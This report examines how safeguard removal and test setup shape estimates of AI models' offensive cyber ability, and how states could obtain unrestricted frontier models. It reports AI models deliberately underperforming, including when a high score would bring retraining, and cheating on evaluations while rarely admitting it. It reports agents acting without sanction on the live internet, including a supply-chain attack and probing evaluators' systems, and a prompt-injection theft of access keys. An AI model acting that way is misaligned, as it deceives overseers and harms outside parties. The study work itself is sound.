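David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, made a comparison closer to a real cyber test. They paired four open-weight models with versions that other people had altered to refuse less, and ran both as agents on 30 small security tasks. The tasks included finding a flaw in a piece of code, showing that an attacker could reach it, triggering it safely, and checking that a repair worked. Each model had 150 runs, five per task.

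| Model | Successes, original | Successes, altered version | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 21 of 150 (14.0%) | +13.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | 16 of 150 (10.7%) | +10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | −3.3 |

In the first row, the altered version of Gemma 4 31B did better than the original mainly because its answers were more concrete. It named the relevant functions and other parts of the code about twice as often. Refusals don't explain the difference, because neither version refused anything in these runs. Telling the original that the work was authorised and defensive didn't help, and it still failed all 50 runs on a subset of ten tasks.

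David and Gervais had set conditions in advance for attributing such a difference to safety training. One was that the altered model should have no similar advantage on ordinary programming. Both Gemma models failed this check, since their altered versions were also much better at programming tasks unrelated to security. The alteration, or some other difference between the two copies, had evidently changed the model's general performance. David and Gervais don't establish the cause, but they note that such versions can differ from the original in numerical precision or prompt format, as well as in their refusals.

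The altered Llama model failed in 124 of its 150 runs because it could not use the tools properly, compared with 35 for the original. A tester who had only the altered version would have concluded that Llama 3.1 had no ability at these tasks, although the original could do at least a few of them. The drop for Qwen was small enough to be due to chance.

Both Gemma models, original and altered, scored zero on the two hardest kinds of task, triggering a flaw and checking a repair. Triggering a flaw is the closest of the five kinds to an attack. The safety gap on that task is zero because neither version could do it, so the result doesn't show how much refusals would hide in a model that could. The test setup also affected the scores. On the ten-task subset, the altered 31B model succeeded in 5 of 50 runs when it had to follow strict rules for writing commands, and in 10 of 50 when the software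 corrected common slips.

Gemma 4 is a 2026 model, but it is small and much less capable than Astra. Saebo and colleagues tested the strongest closed models only with safeguards on. Five of these models scored zero on risky tasks, so their safety gap equals whatever they would score on the same tasks with safeguards off. Astra's full score on ExploitBench, probably with only its filters off, suggests that the gap for writing exploits is very large, but ExploitBench is a different test from the one Saebo and colleagues used.

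### Side effects of helpful-only training

A developer's own helpful-only model should be better for these tests than a version altered by an outsider. In 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, examined how well such models work. They tested helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to see which faults would appear.

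The researchers tested the models' behaviour more than their skill. They ran a standard test of whether the models would comply with harmful requests, then asked the models how they felt about their answers. They also tested for hostile or power-seeking statements, agreement with a user's delusions, and answers that followed the Chinese government's line. Another test checked whether a model would obey a system prompt (standing instructions from its operator) that told it to refuse harmful requests.

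#### Incomplete compliance

The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. This is the most serious of the faults for a cyber test, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, which is the error helpful-only models are meant to prevent. Testers can also easily miss the problem, since they may not count refusals from a model that is supposed to never refuse.

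How many refusals remain can depend on how long a model has been trained against them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) followed several models that were trained first to take on a particular character and then not to refuse. Partway through the second stage, they gave harmful answers to 51% to 71% of requests, compared with 82% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. After twice as much training, they reached 85% to 91%, close to gpt-oss-20b's 92%. With a different training signal, they rose only from 16% to 32% at the earlier point to 57% to 73% at the later one. A tester could reasonably describe any of these versions as trained not to refuse, but a cyber score from one of the earlier versions would be hard to interpret.

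#### Poor steerability

Most of the helpful-only models kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse. A model that has learned to disregard one kind of restriction might also disregard others, such as a tester's limits on which machines it may attack. It could then reach its goal by a forbidden shortcut, which would inflate its score, or do damage outside the test. The study did not test for this, and the models could follow other system prompts, which is evidence against it.

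#### Leftover censorship

Political questions provide the clearest evidence that safety training does more to a model than teach it to refuse. On topics sensitive in China, the original Qwen3.5-35B refused 21% of questions and gave the Chinese Communist Party's view on 72.5%, for a total of 93.5%. The altered version refused none but gave the party's view on 96.5%. Counting only refusals would have made the change look like a complete success, even though the model now gave the party's view more often.

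Leftover political censorship would hardly affect results on a cyber range, but leftover vagueness about hacking would matter a good deal. A model trained to withhold operational details might stay vague after someone removed its outright refusals. It would then attempt every task and fail many of them, and its failures would look like a lack of skill, like the soft refusals that Meta suspected. The researchers did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to read the transcripts of failed runs.

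#### Other faults

Some of the altered and helpful-only models made hostile statements. The worst was Jinx-32B, an altered version of Qwen3-32B, which sometimes invented system instructions telling it to ignore human laws. An agent that invents instructions during a 15-hour run could easily lose track of its task. Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 also often expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer the model had just given. This would matter less when the agent works alone than when a person questions it during the test. Most of the models supported users' delusions, which could reinforce an operator's wrong theory about the target but would rarely come up in an unattended run.

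Training a model not to refuse doesn't inevitably cause these faults. When the researchers trained later versions to have a consistent helpful-only character, those versions made fewer hostile statements, expressed less regret and obeyed system prompts better. Compliance stayed high, but the models still agreed with deluded users.

### How much ability survives

Zhao and Dong (2025) claim in *Jinx* that removing refusals from a series of models, including Jinx-32B, largely preserved the models' abilities, with minor degradation. They compared each model with its original on refusing harmful requests, following verifiable instructions (such as writing more than 400 words), answering graduate-level science questions and solving mathematics problems.

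| Model | Refusals of harmful requests, original and Jinx | Instructions followed | Science questions correct | Mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84%, 0% | 71.1%, 68.6% | 57.6%, 51.5% | 75.0%, 63.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86%, 0% | 73.2%, 69.9% | 60.3%, 59.1% | 81.6%, 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89%, 0% | 70.9%, 70.0% | 66.9%, 62.6% | 87.1%, 80.1% |

"Minor" is a fair description of the 14B model's losses, but it understates those of the other two. The 8B model lost almost 12 percentage points in mathematics, and the 32B model lost 7. Some of this may be noise, since the mathematics test has only 64 problems, but every score in the table fell. None of the tests involved hacking or working as an agent, where the altered Llama model failed badly.

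A model with its refusals removed can keep most of its knowledge and still be an unreliable agent, so the claim that ability survives is compatible with the finding that helpful-only models have serious faults. Jinx-32B refused none of the 100 harmful requests in Zhao and Dong's test, but the later study found that it still refused some questions on topics sensitive in China. It followed instructions about the form of an answer almost as well as the original model did, but that is little evidence of whether it would respect a limit on its behaviour.

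When comparing a developer's model with a state's, the variation in how much ability models lose matters more than the average loss. Zhao and Dong altered both the 8B and the 14B model, and one lost much more than the other. A state's engineers would produce their own variant with its own side effects, so a developer's helpful-only model could be weaker or stronger than theirs even if both started from the same weights. If the helpful-only version does as well as the ordinary model on programming tasks that neither refuses, the removal probably did little general harm. If it does worse, its hacking score is probably too low as well. A developer could check this with little effort by using the same controls as David and Gervais.

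### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. This is not evidence that Astra does so in ordinary cyber tests, where nobody asks it to.

The result limits what a tester can conclude from finding nothing suspicious. In an update to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. The concern applies only to poor results, because a model cannot fake a takeover of Zero Energy.

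Testers may need to watch helpful-only models more closely than ordinary ones for deliberate underperformance. In the 2026 study of helpful-only models' faults, researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems along with a goal that a good score would harm. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than the ordinary version, which often recognised the situation as a test and rejected it. Some of the researchers' own helpful-only models occasionally held back even without an assigned goal, after reading that high scores would lead to retraining. Cyber tests don't normally include such a warning, but the result could be falsely low if a tester leaves documents about the consequences of a high score where the agent can read them.

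## What tests without safeguards have found, and under what conditions

Refusals can make a model fail a hacking test, but the most striking results of 2026 are successes, so the main doubt is whether they would hold outside the test setting. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. If the test networks are easier to attack than the ones a state wants to enter, the scores overstate how well the models would perform for a state attacker.

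### "The Last Ones"

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had gained access to the network. The range had no active defenders or defensive tooling. AISI already knew that this mattered, since Ghanem had described plans in February 2025 for ranges that would include such tooling.

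Scores on the range soon rose. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same version of Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Such scores depend partly on how much computing the tester lets an agent use. AISI has found that raising this limit changes the agent's measured ability.

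"The Last Ones" also has a ready-made route, so a persistent agent can succeed by finding what the designers left for it.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range without such a route. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, relying on another outlet's summary, that the NCSC found no complete path to the target. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would finish the range.

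The network has three parts, for corporate work, management and research. Each is a separate "forest" in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, so an intruder who takes over the corporate part does not automatically control the research part. Help Net Security lists several other protections. Administrators use a dedicated machine, which keeps their passwords off ordinary computers where an intruder might find them. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which blocks a common type of attack that relays another user's login. The machines also run endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious behaviour.

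The agents had to recover the administrator's password hash. Windows can accept this hash in place of the password, so an intruder who has it can log in as the administrator. The hash is a 128-bit number, so the agents could not have found it by a lucky guess.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
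| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solution | No solution |

Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 at OpenAI's public prices.

GPT-6.2 Astra differed from the earlier Astra model only in time and cost, taking a little over a third as long and costing about 40% as much. AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November. Twelve runs of this length would not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run some at the same time. An attacker could likewise run the model against several targets at once.

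The models also analysed network protocols, operating system internals and the cryptography protecting the services, a kind of research AISI had not seen agents do on its earlier ranges. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI's forecasts had been too low all year, although the institute kept raising them. It adds that AISI considers the new behaviour consistent with OpenAI's decision to class both models as Critical for cybersecurity.

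AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduces its results with the claim that the models compromised "a more secure network without human help". The evidence supports the claim that the network was more secure than "The Last Ones", but it is harder to say whether it was as secure as the networks that states target.

### Which way each condition pushes the estimate

The table compares Zero Energy with a state using the same model to attack a similar real network. "Too high" means the test overstates how capable the state would be.

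| Condition in the test | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards disabled | Little, or slightly too low |
| No human defenders | Too high |
| Some Windows protections off, old patches | Too high |
| Unintended access to internal systems | Too high, unless the state already has access |
| Narrow goal | Too high |
| Small network without cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |
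| Internet off | Too low |
| No human operator helping the model | Too low |

"Too low" here means that a state might finish sooner, avoid detection better or succeed against a harder network. It cannot refer to the success rate, because the Astra models solved every completed run.

#### Safeguards

A state with its own copy of a model would face no classifiers, so the test resembles a state's situation in that respect. AISI probably left the refusal training in place, though. It says specifically that it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for its July tests, and Out-Law, a legal news service, writes that it disabled "some" of the models' safeguards. Any remaining refusals may have slowed the Astra models, if they declined one approach and had to look for another.

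#### Defenders

The lack of human defenders probably inflates the estimate more than anything else. Nobody was reading alerts, disconnecting machines or resetting passwords, and defenders would have had plenty of time to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted longer than a working day, and GPT-6 Astra's lasted almost two full days.

The agents also had no instruction to avoid detection. Trial and error against a service tends to leave failed connections and crashed programs in the logs. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable but warns that this helps only if defenders react in time.

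A small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 detectable actions, and each has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then shuts the intruder out. The chance of completing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. These numbers are invented, and the chances would not be independent in practice, but an agent that always succeeds on an unmonitored network could similarly fail most of the time when a security team is watching.

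The result is therefore much better evidence about networks that nobody watches closely than about a defence ministry with analysts on duty all night. A state may want to enter both, but its hardest and most valuable targets are more likely to be closely watched.

#### Windows protections and patches

AISI turned off virtualization-based security because it did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This set of Windows features isolates sensitive data from the rest of the operating system. One of the features, Credential Guard, protects the login secrets in a computer's memory that intruders often steal to move from machine to machine.

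How much easier this made the test depends on the route the agents took. Credential Guard does not protect the account database on a domain controller, the server that checks logins for the whole domain, so it would not have stopped an agent that already controlled that server from copying the administrator's hash. It might have blocked an earlier step.

The systems also had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so they were at least two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. This made the network easier to attack than one whose owner patches promptly. But such a delay is less unusual in practice, as the NCSC still has to urge organisations to patch within hours instead of days.

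#### Access to internal systems

AISI meant the agents to break into externally reachable machines first and then work inwards. But the misconfigured router let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services and domain controllers directly. AISI described this as starting from "assumed compromise", the position of an intruder who already has a foothold.

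The agents' success is weak evidence that they could have completed the opening stage AISI designed, because a router misconfiguration let them skip it. They arguably still deserve some credit, since they had to discover the mistake and work out how to use it. Real companies misconfigure routers too, and when a network has no planted route, attackers can only get in through somebody's mistake.

The error also makes AISI's failed forecast harder to interpret. AISI predicted how long the range would hold as designed, but the models attacked a range that contained the error, so the result doesn't show whether the forecast would have failed without it. AISI plans to tighten the isolation in the next version and to test agents from both outside and inside the network.

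#### The target and the people around it

Recovering one hash is a small part of many state operations. A spy service may need to find particular documents, copy them out without attracting attention and keep its access for months. Zero Energy did not test any of this, so its results would overstate a model's ability to run such an operation from start to finish.

The network was unusually simple, which could make the estimate too high or too low. A small network takes less time to search, but this one had no real users to trick and none of the neglected old systems that provide some of the easiest openings in a real company. It also had no cloud services, which AISI noted is unusual today. The models could do better or worse on a network that uses them.

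AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. An experienced operator could drop a hopeless line of attack early or forbid an experiment likely to set off an alarm. The missing measurement is a serious gap in the evidence about states, because people direct their operations.

### How the NCSC reads the result

The NCSC published its interpretation, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), alongside AISI's report. Haigh's main claim is that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks without human help. He bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

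If a model can defeat a well-configured network, it can probably defeat some badly configured ones, whether or not the attacker is a state. The argument is strongest for organisations without a security team, because the test had no defenders either. It does not establish what share of networks is vulnerable, and the NCSC gives no figure.

Haigh also said that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The NCSC helped review the range, so it isn't an independent check on AISI's methods, but its caution goes against any interest it might have in making the test look realistic. The speed of the change justifies the NCSC's advice to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date, even if Zero Energy is only a rough model of a real company.

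### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real products as well as simulated tasks. Its FrontierCyber suite gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and an objective that Irregular can verify. As in Zero Energy, the challenges have no planted vulnerability or prepared route to the objective. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

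| Irregular's predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned the difficulty labels by prediction, and they are evidently a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for these models, at least below Elite. Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on the Easy challenges than on either. The overall increase from 34 to 86 does not depend on the labels.

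During these tests, Astra found and exploited several zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the products' makers. One was in a widely used open-source database system, where Astra's exploit let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another let Astra run code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised page, so a real attacker would need a further exploit to get past it. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found a way for an app to alter or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

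These discoveries are more direct evidence about real attacks than the takeover of a simulated company, because real organisations run the same software. They also make it less likely that the Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy only because of quirks in that range. Still, Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy "hardened", but some Windows protections were off and its patches were two months old, so it probably wasn't hardened in Irregular's sense.

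Irregular's other two suites used more controlled tasks. On CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks with many stages, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%, and it solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. The Atomic Challenges test single skills:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
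| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Evasion is the only one of the three skills in which Astra barely improved on Sol. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. It always succeeded at the other two skills, so the two challenges it never solved must have tested evasion. It solved the other evasion challenges at least once, so part of its problem was inconsistency. In a real attack, unlike in a test, an intruder may not get another try after defenders notice it.

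Irregular does not say which variant of Astra it tested or whether any safeguards were off. This matters most for the evasion score, because hiding an attack from security software is openly offensive, and OpenAI's ordinary models refuse most openly offensive requests even with their filters off. Refusals could therefore explain why two models of such different ability scored almost the same, and a state's version without refusals might do better. It is just as possible that the same challenges were too hard for both models. A count of refusals on the evasion challenges would help distinguish these explanations.

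### Cheating

AISI defines cheating as breaking a stated rule, or reaching the goal by a shortcut that the task wasn't designed to allow. In July 2026 it reported on five leading models, after running each one 475 times. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, all five cheated. They looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions, probed the evaluation software, attacked systems unrelated to the task, and sometimes guessed.

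More capable models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers trained the models. Cheating can therefore raise models' scores and also distort comparisons between them.

Different kinds of cheating make a hacking score misleading in different ways. A model that finds a published solution to a puzzle has shown that it can search the web, but that solution won't help it against a new target. Breaking out of the test environment does take real hacking skill, though not the skill being tested. In one case, AISI accidentally gave a model an unsolvable task. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. A state attacker has no test rules to obey and would treat this kind of workaround as a normal part of an attack.

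Testers have trouble catching this cheating. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models identified the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI now combines manual review with another AI model that monitors the runs, but this may not keep working as models improve.

Cheating is an unlikely explanation for the Zero Energy results. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look anything up, and they could not have guessed the hash. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI also monitored their actions separately to keep them within the limits of the test. The forged connections through the router are a borderline case. They fit part of AISI's definition of cheating because they were a shortcut it had not meant to allow, but they used a flaw in the target network, and AISI attributes them to its own mistake.

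### Testing without the internet

AISI used to give agents internet access on purpose. It said it wanted the tests to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and such an attacker can go online. In late July 2026, it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs.

The agents then used the connection against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, according to its technical report as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or a supplier it relies on. AISI named the internet access and the disabled safeguards among five factors that may have contributed.

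Other testers have had similar problems. Four AI developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October, according to an executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). About half affected an outside party. In some of Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. The executive's own tally is above 80 cases, but Mitiga sells security products. In mid-October, NIST and two other American agencies published guidance on preparing for such incidents.

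On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its tests and the work still to do. AISI ran all of its Zero Energy evaluations offline. The July incident is the obvious reason, and keeping the agents away from real targets was sensible regardless of any effect on the score.

But it kept the agents from looking up the manual for an unfamiliar service, downloading attack tools or renting more computers, all of which any real attacker can do. The patches on Zero Energy, for example, were old. After a security update, researchers often publish descriptions of the flaw it fixes, and sometimes working exploits. An attacker could have searched for flaws fixed since September, while the agents had only what they had learned in training and the tools on their starting machine. They presumably spent some of the 15 hours making the other tools they needed.

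Testing offline had little effect on the estimate for Zero Energy, since the Astra models succeeded anyway. The effect could be larger on a harder range, where an agent might fail because it lacked one published fact that a real intruder would find in minutes. An offline failure is therefore weaker evidence about what a state attacker could do than an offline success.

Testers can copy manuals, vulnerability reports and attack tools into the closed network to replace some of what the agents lose. They can also simulate the outside parties. In September, AISI used simulations to test whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for, and found that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The rest of the internet is much harder to reproduce, because a company's suppliers, leaked passwords and employees who give away information are specific to that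 company, and testers would have to invent them all for a fictional one.

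## How a state could obtain a frontier model that does not refuse

AISI could run the Astra models on Zero Energy without their cyber safeguards because OpenAI cooperated. Using the test score to judge what a state attacker could do means assuming that the state can get a comparable model and run it without refusals or a provider watching. There are six main routes to such a model, and few states have access to all of them.

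| Route | States that have it | Distance behind the frontier | Can the provider watch? | Closest tested variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer on the state's own soil | The United States; China, for its own models | None for the United States; for China, the gap between its developers and the American ones | Only if the state allows it | Helpful-only |
| Access by agreement | Governments that a developer approves | Little or none | Yes | Trusted-access |
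| Theft of weights | Probably only states with leading cyber services | None on the day of the theft, then growing | No | Classifiers-off at first, helpful-only after retraining |
| Published weights | Any state with the hardware | Months | No | Open-weight with refusals removed |
| Training a copy on the model's outputs | States whose developers can train large models | Behind the copied model by an unknown amount | During the copying, but not afterwards | Open-weight with refusals removed |
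| Ordinary accounts under false pretences | Any state | None for models on public sale | Yes, though attackers hide | None; this is the ordinary product |

Public evidence is most plentiful for ordinary accounts, partly because providers can see what happens on their own services, and it becomes scarcer the more private the route is.

### A developer on the state's own soil

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are American companies. If one of them agreed to help an American intelligence service, it could supply the helpful-only version of a model that its own staff use, even before the model's public release. The service could run the model on government machines, where no company employee would see the requests. A test without safeguards most closely resembles a state's position when the state obtains the model this way.

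The public evidence of such cooperation is about testing. NIST has run American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, and OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to work with government agencies to test Astra. Neither shows that an American service has a helpful-only model or attacks anyone with one. A government would probably classify such an arrangement, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that none exists.

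China also has capable developers, and its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. But a Chinese service may not need to compel anyone, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Cooperation could still give the service unreleased models, versions from before refusal training, and engineers who know how to retrain them. China has trained hackers as well as model developers. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* that the country has spent a decade building up its training of hackers.

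A state that uses a domestic company's AI service, rather than running a model privately, may have its requests sent to a foreign developer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed he was asking Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. DeepSeek also forwarded requests from engineers building a system for a Chinese police bureau.

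If Anthropic's account is right, these users thought they were giving their work to a Chinese company, but an American company saw it. A service that ran the published weights on its own machines would avoid this exposure.

### Access by agreement

Allied governments can get a less restricted model by asking the developer. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI supplies advanced cyber models to NATO's Communications and Information Agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses the programme to protect civilian infrastructure.

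OpenAI describes all this as defensive. The agencies review software, investigate suspicious activity, and develop and test fixes. Poland's computer emergency team, for example, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router operating system, and MikroTik fixed them.

An attacker could use the same finding if the agency kept it secret, so whether the use is defensive or offensive depends mostly on what happens after the discovery. OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre, in which participants built and deployed AI agents "for cyber operations". That phrase could include attacks, although this was a training exercise that emphasised human oversight.

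NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so that monthly volume would cover roughly 4,100 such runs if OpenAI and AISI count tokens the same way. A government with this access would therefore have plenty of capacity for attacks. The obstacles are the programme's terms, the model's remaining refusals, and OpenAI's monitoring.

Trusted access is a poor route for a secret operation, even for a friendly state, because the American company providing the model monitors its use and would hold records of the operation. A test of a trusted-access model is a good guide to what a friendly state's agencies can do in their authorised work, which a test of a helpful-only model would overstate.

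### Theft of the weights

A state that stole a model's weights could run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring. An intelligence service capable of the theft could probably also find people able to train away the refusals.

In a 2024 study, RAND matched each of its five attacker categories with a level of security intended to stop it. RAND judged that developers could not yet reach the highest level, which is meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations, and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Its advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and using hardware that protects them while the model runs.

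In August 2026, OpenAI promised some measures of this kind for its more capable models: stronger protection and encryption of model weights, restricted network access and isolated test environments. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. When it released Astra in September, OpenAI said it had taken steps including stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights.

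A thief can't use an encrypted checkpoint without the key. But a provider has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the machines that run it, or recruits an employee who can reach the key, may still succeed. OpenAI does not say in its announcements how capable an attacker the measures should stop. After the Hugging Face attack, it also needed some of these measures to keep its own agents from breaking out of their test environments. An outsider therefore can't tell from the announcements how Astra's security compares with RAND's top level.

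A state could also try to reach a model through companies that work with its developer. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group, which it calls GTG-50020, that planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment, causing it to reveal the vendor's access keys for several models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release version of Claude, and all of them failed. Anthropic says its own systems were never breached. Success would have let the group use an unreleased model, but would not necessarily have given it a copy of the weights. The group's failure is also only weak evidence that a state would fail, because a state could spend years on the task and place an employee inside the company.

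Google's February 2026 threat report stated that the company had not observed direct attacks by state groups on frontier models, as quoted in TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage*. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) called the models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and found that attackers were targeting the software around them instead. By September, however, Google had observed Chinese groups targeting proprietary AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

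None of these statements reports the theft of a frontier model's weights. They can't rule one out, because Google can report only what it detects, and a leading intelligence service would try hard to leave no trace.

A stolen model would also lose its lead quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra less than ten weeks later, on 10 November. A state that stole GPT-6 Astra on its release day would by then have had a model that took almost three times as long as the newer one to complete Zero Energy, though it still completed it every time. Repeated thefts, or lasting access to a developer's network, would keep the state closer to the frontier.

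### Published weights

Any state with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, and no provider will see what the state does with it. But the best of these models are some months behind the closed ones.

In tests by Saebo and colleagues, three open-weight models from Chinese developers almost never refused to write exploits, so a state could use them for much of this work without altering them. Removing the remaining refusals could make a model less skilled as an agent, but the state's engineers could test several altered versions and keep the best.

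State groups have shown interest in this route for some time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it to look into automating more of the work with DeepSeek. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (November 2026) reported that suspected Chinese espionage groups were experimenting with open-source attack frameworks, and that one group linked to China was building its own.

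Such a framework is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It can send requests to a commercial model or to one on the attacker's own machines, so finding a framework on a server doesn't reveal which kind of model the attacker used. One server that Google examined, whose operator wrote comments in Russian, was connected to both kinds.

The Russian security company F6 counted at least nine state-aligned groups that used AI tools against Russian organisations in 2026, compared with isolated cases the year before, according to CNews' *Гибридный заход* (2026). On one group's server, F6 found traces of CyberStrikeAI, another open-source attack platform. F6 also cites a July 2026 attack in which unknown intruders combined Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run programs, with DeepSeek-v4-pro. Alena Shander, who heads F6's research into cyberattacks,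 said the company had not yet seen a fully autonomous AI attack in real conditions, because such attacks take a lot of resources and are hard to carry out.

F6 sells protection against these groups, and its evidence that AI was involved is sometimes weak. In one case, the evidence was the format of the comments in a malicious script. But F6 describes people directing attacks and using AI as a tool, which matches what American providers have found.

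### Training a copy on the outputs

A developer can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many tasks, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The trained model gains some of the stronger model's skill, but the developer never obtains the stronger model's weights.

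Anthropic attributes several large campaigns of this kind against Claude to Chinese companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

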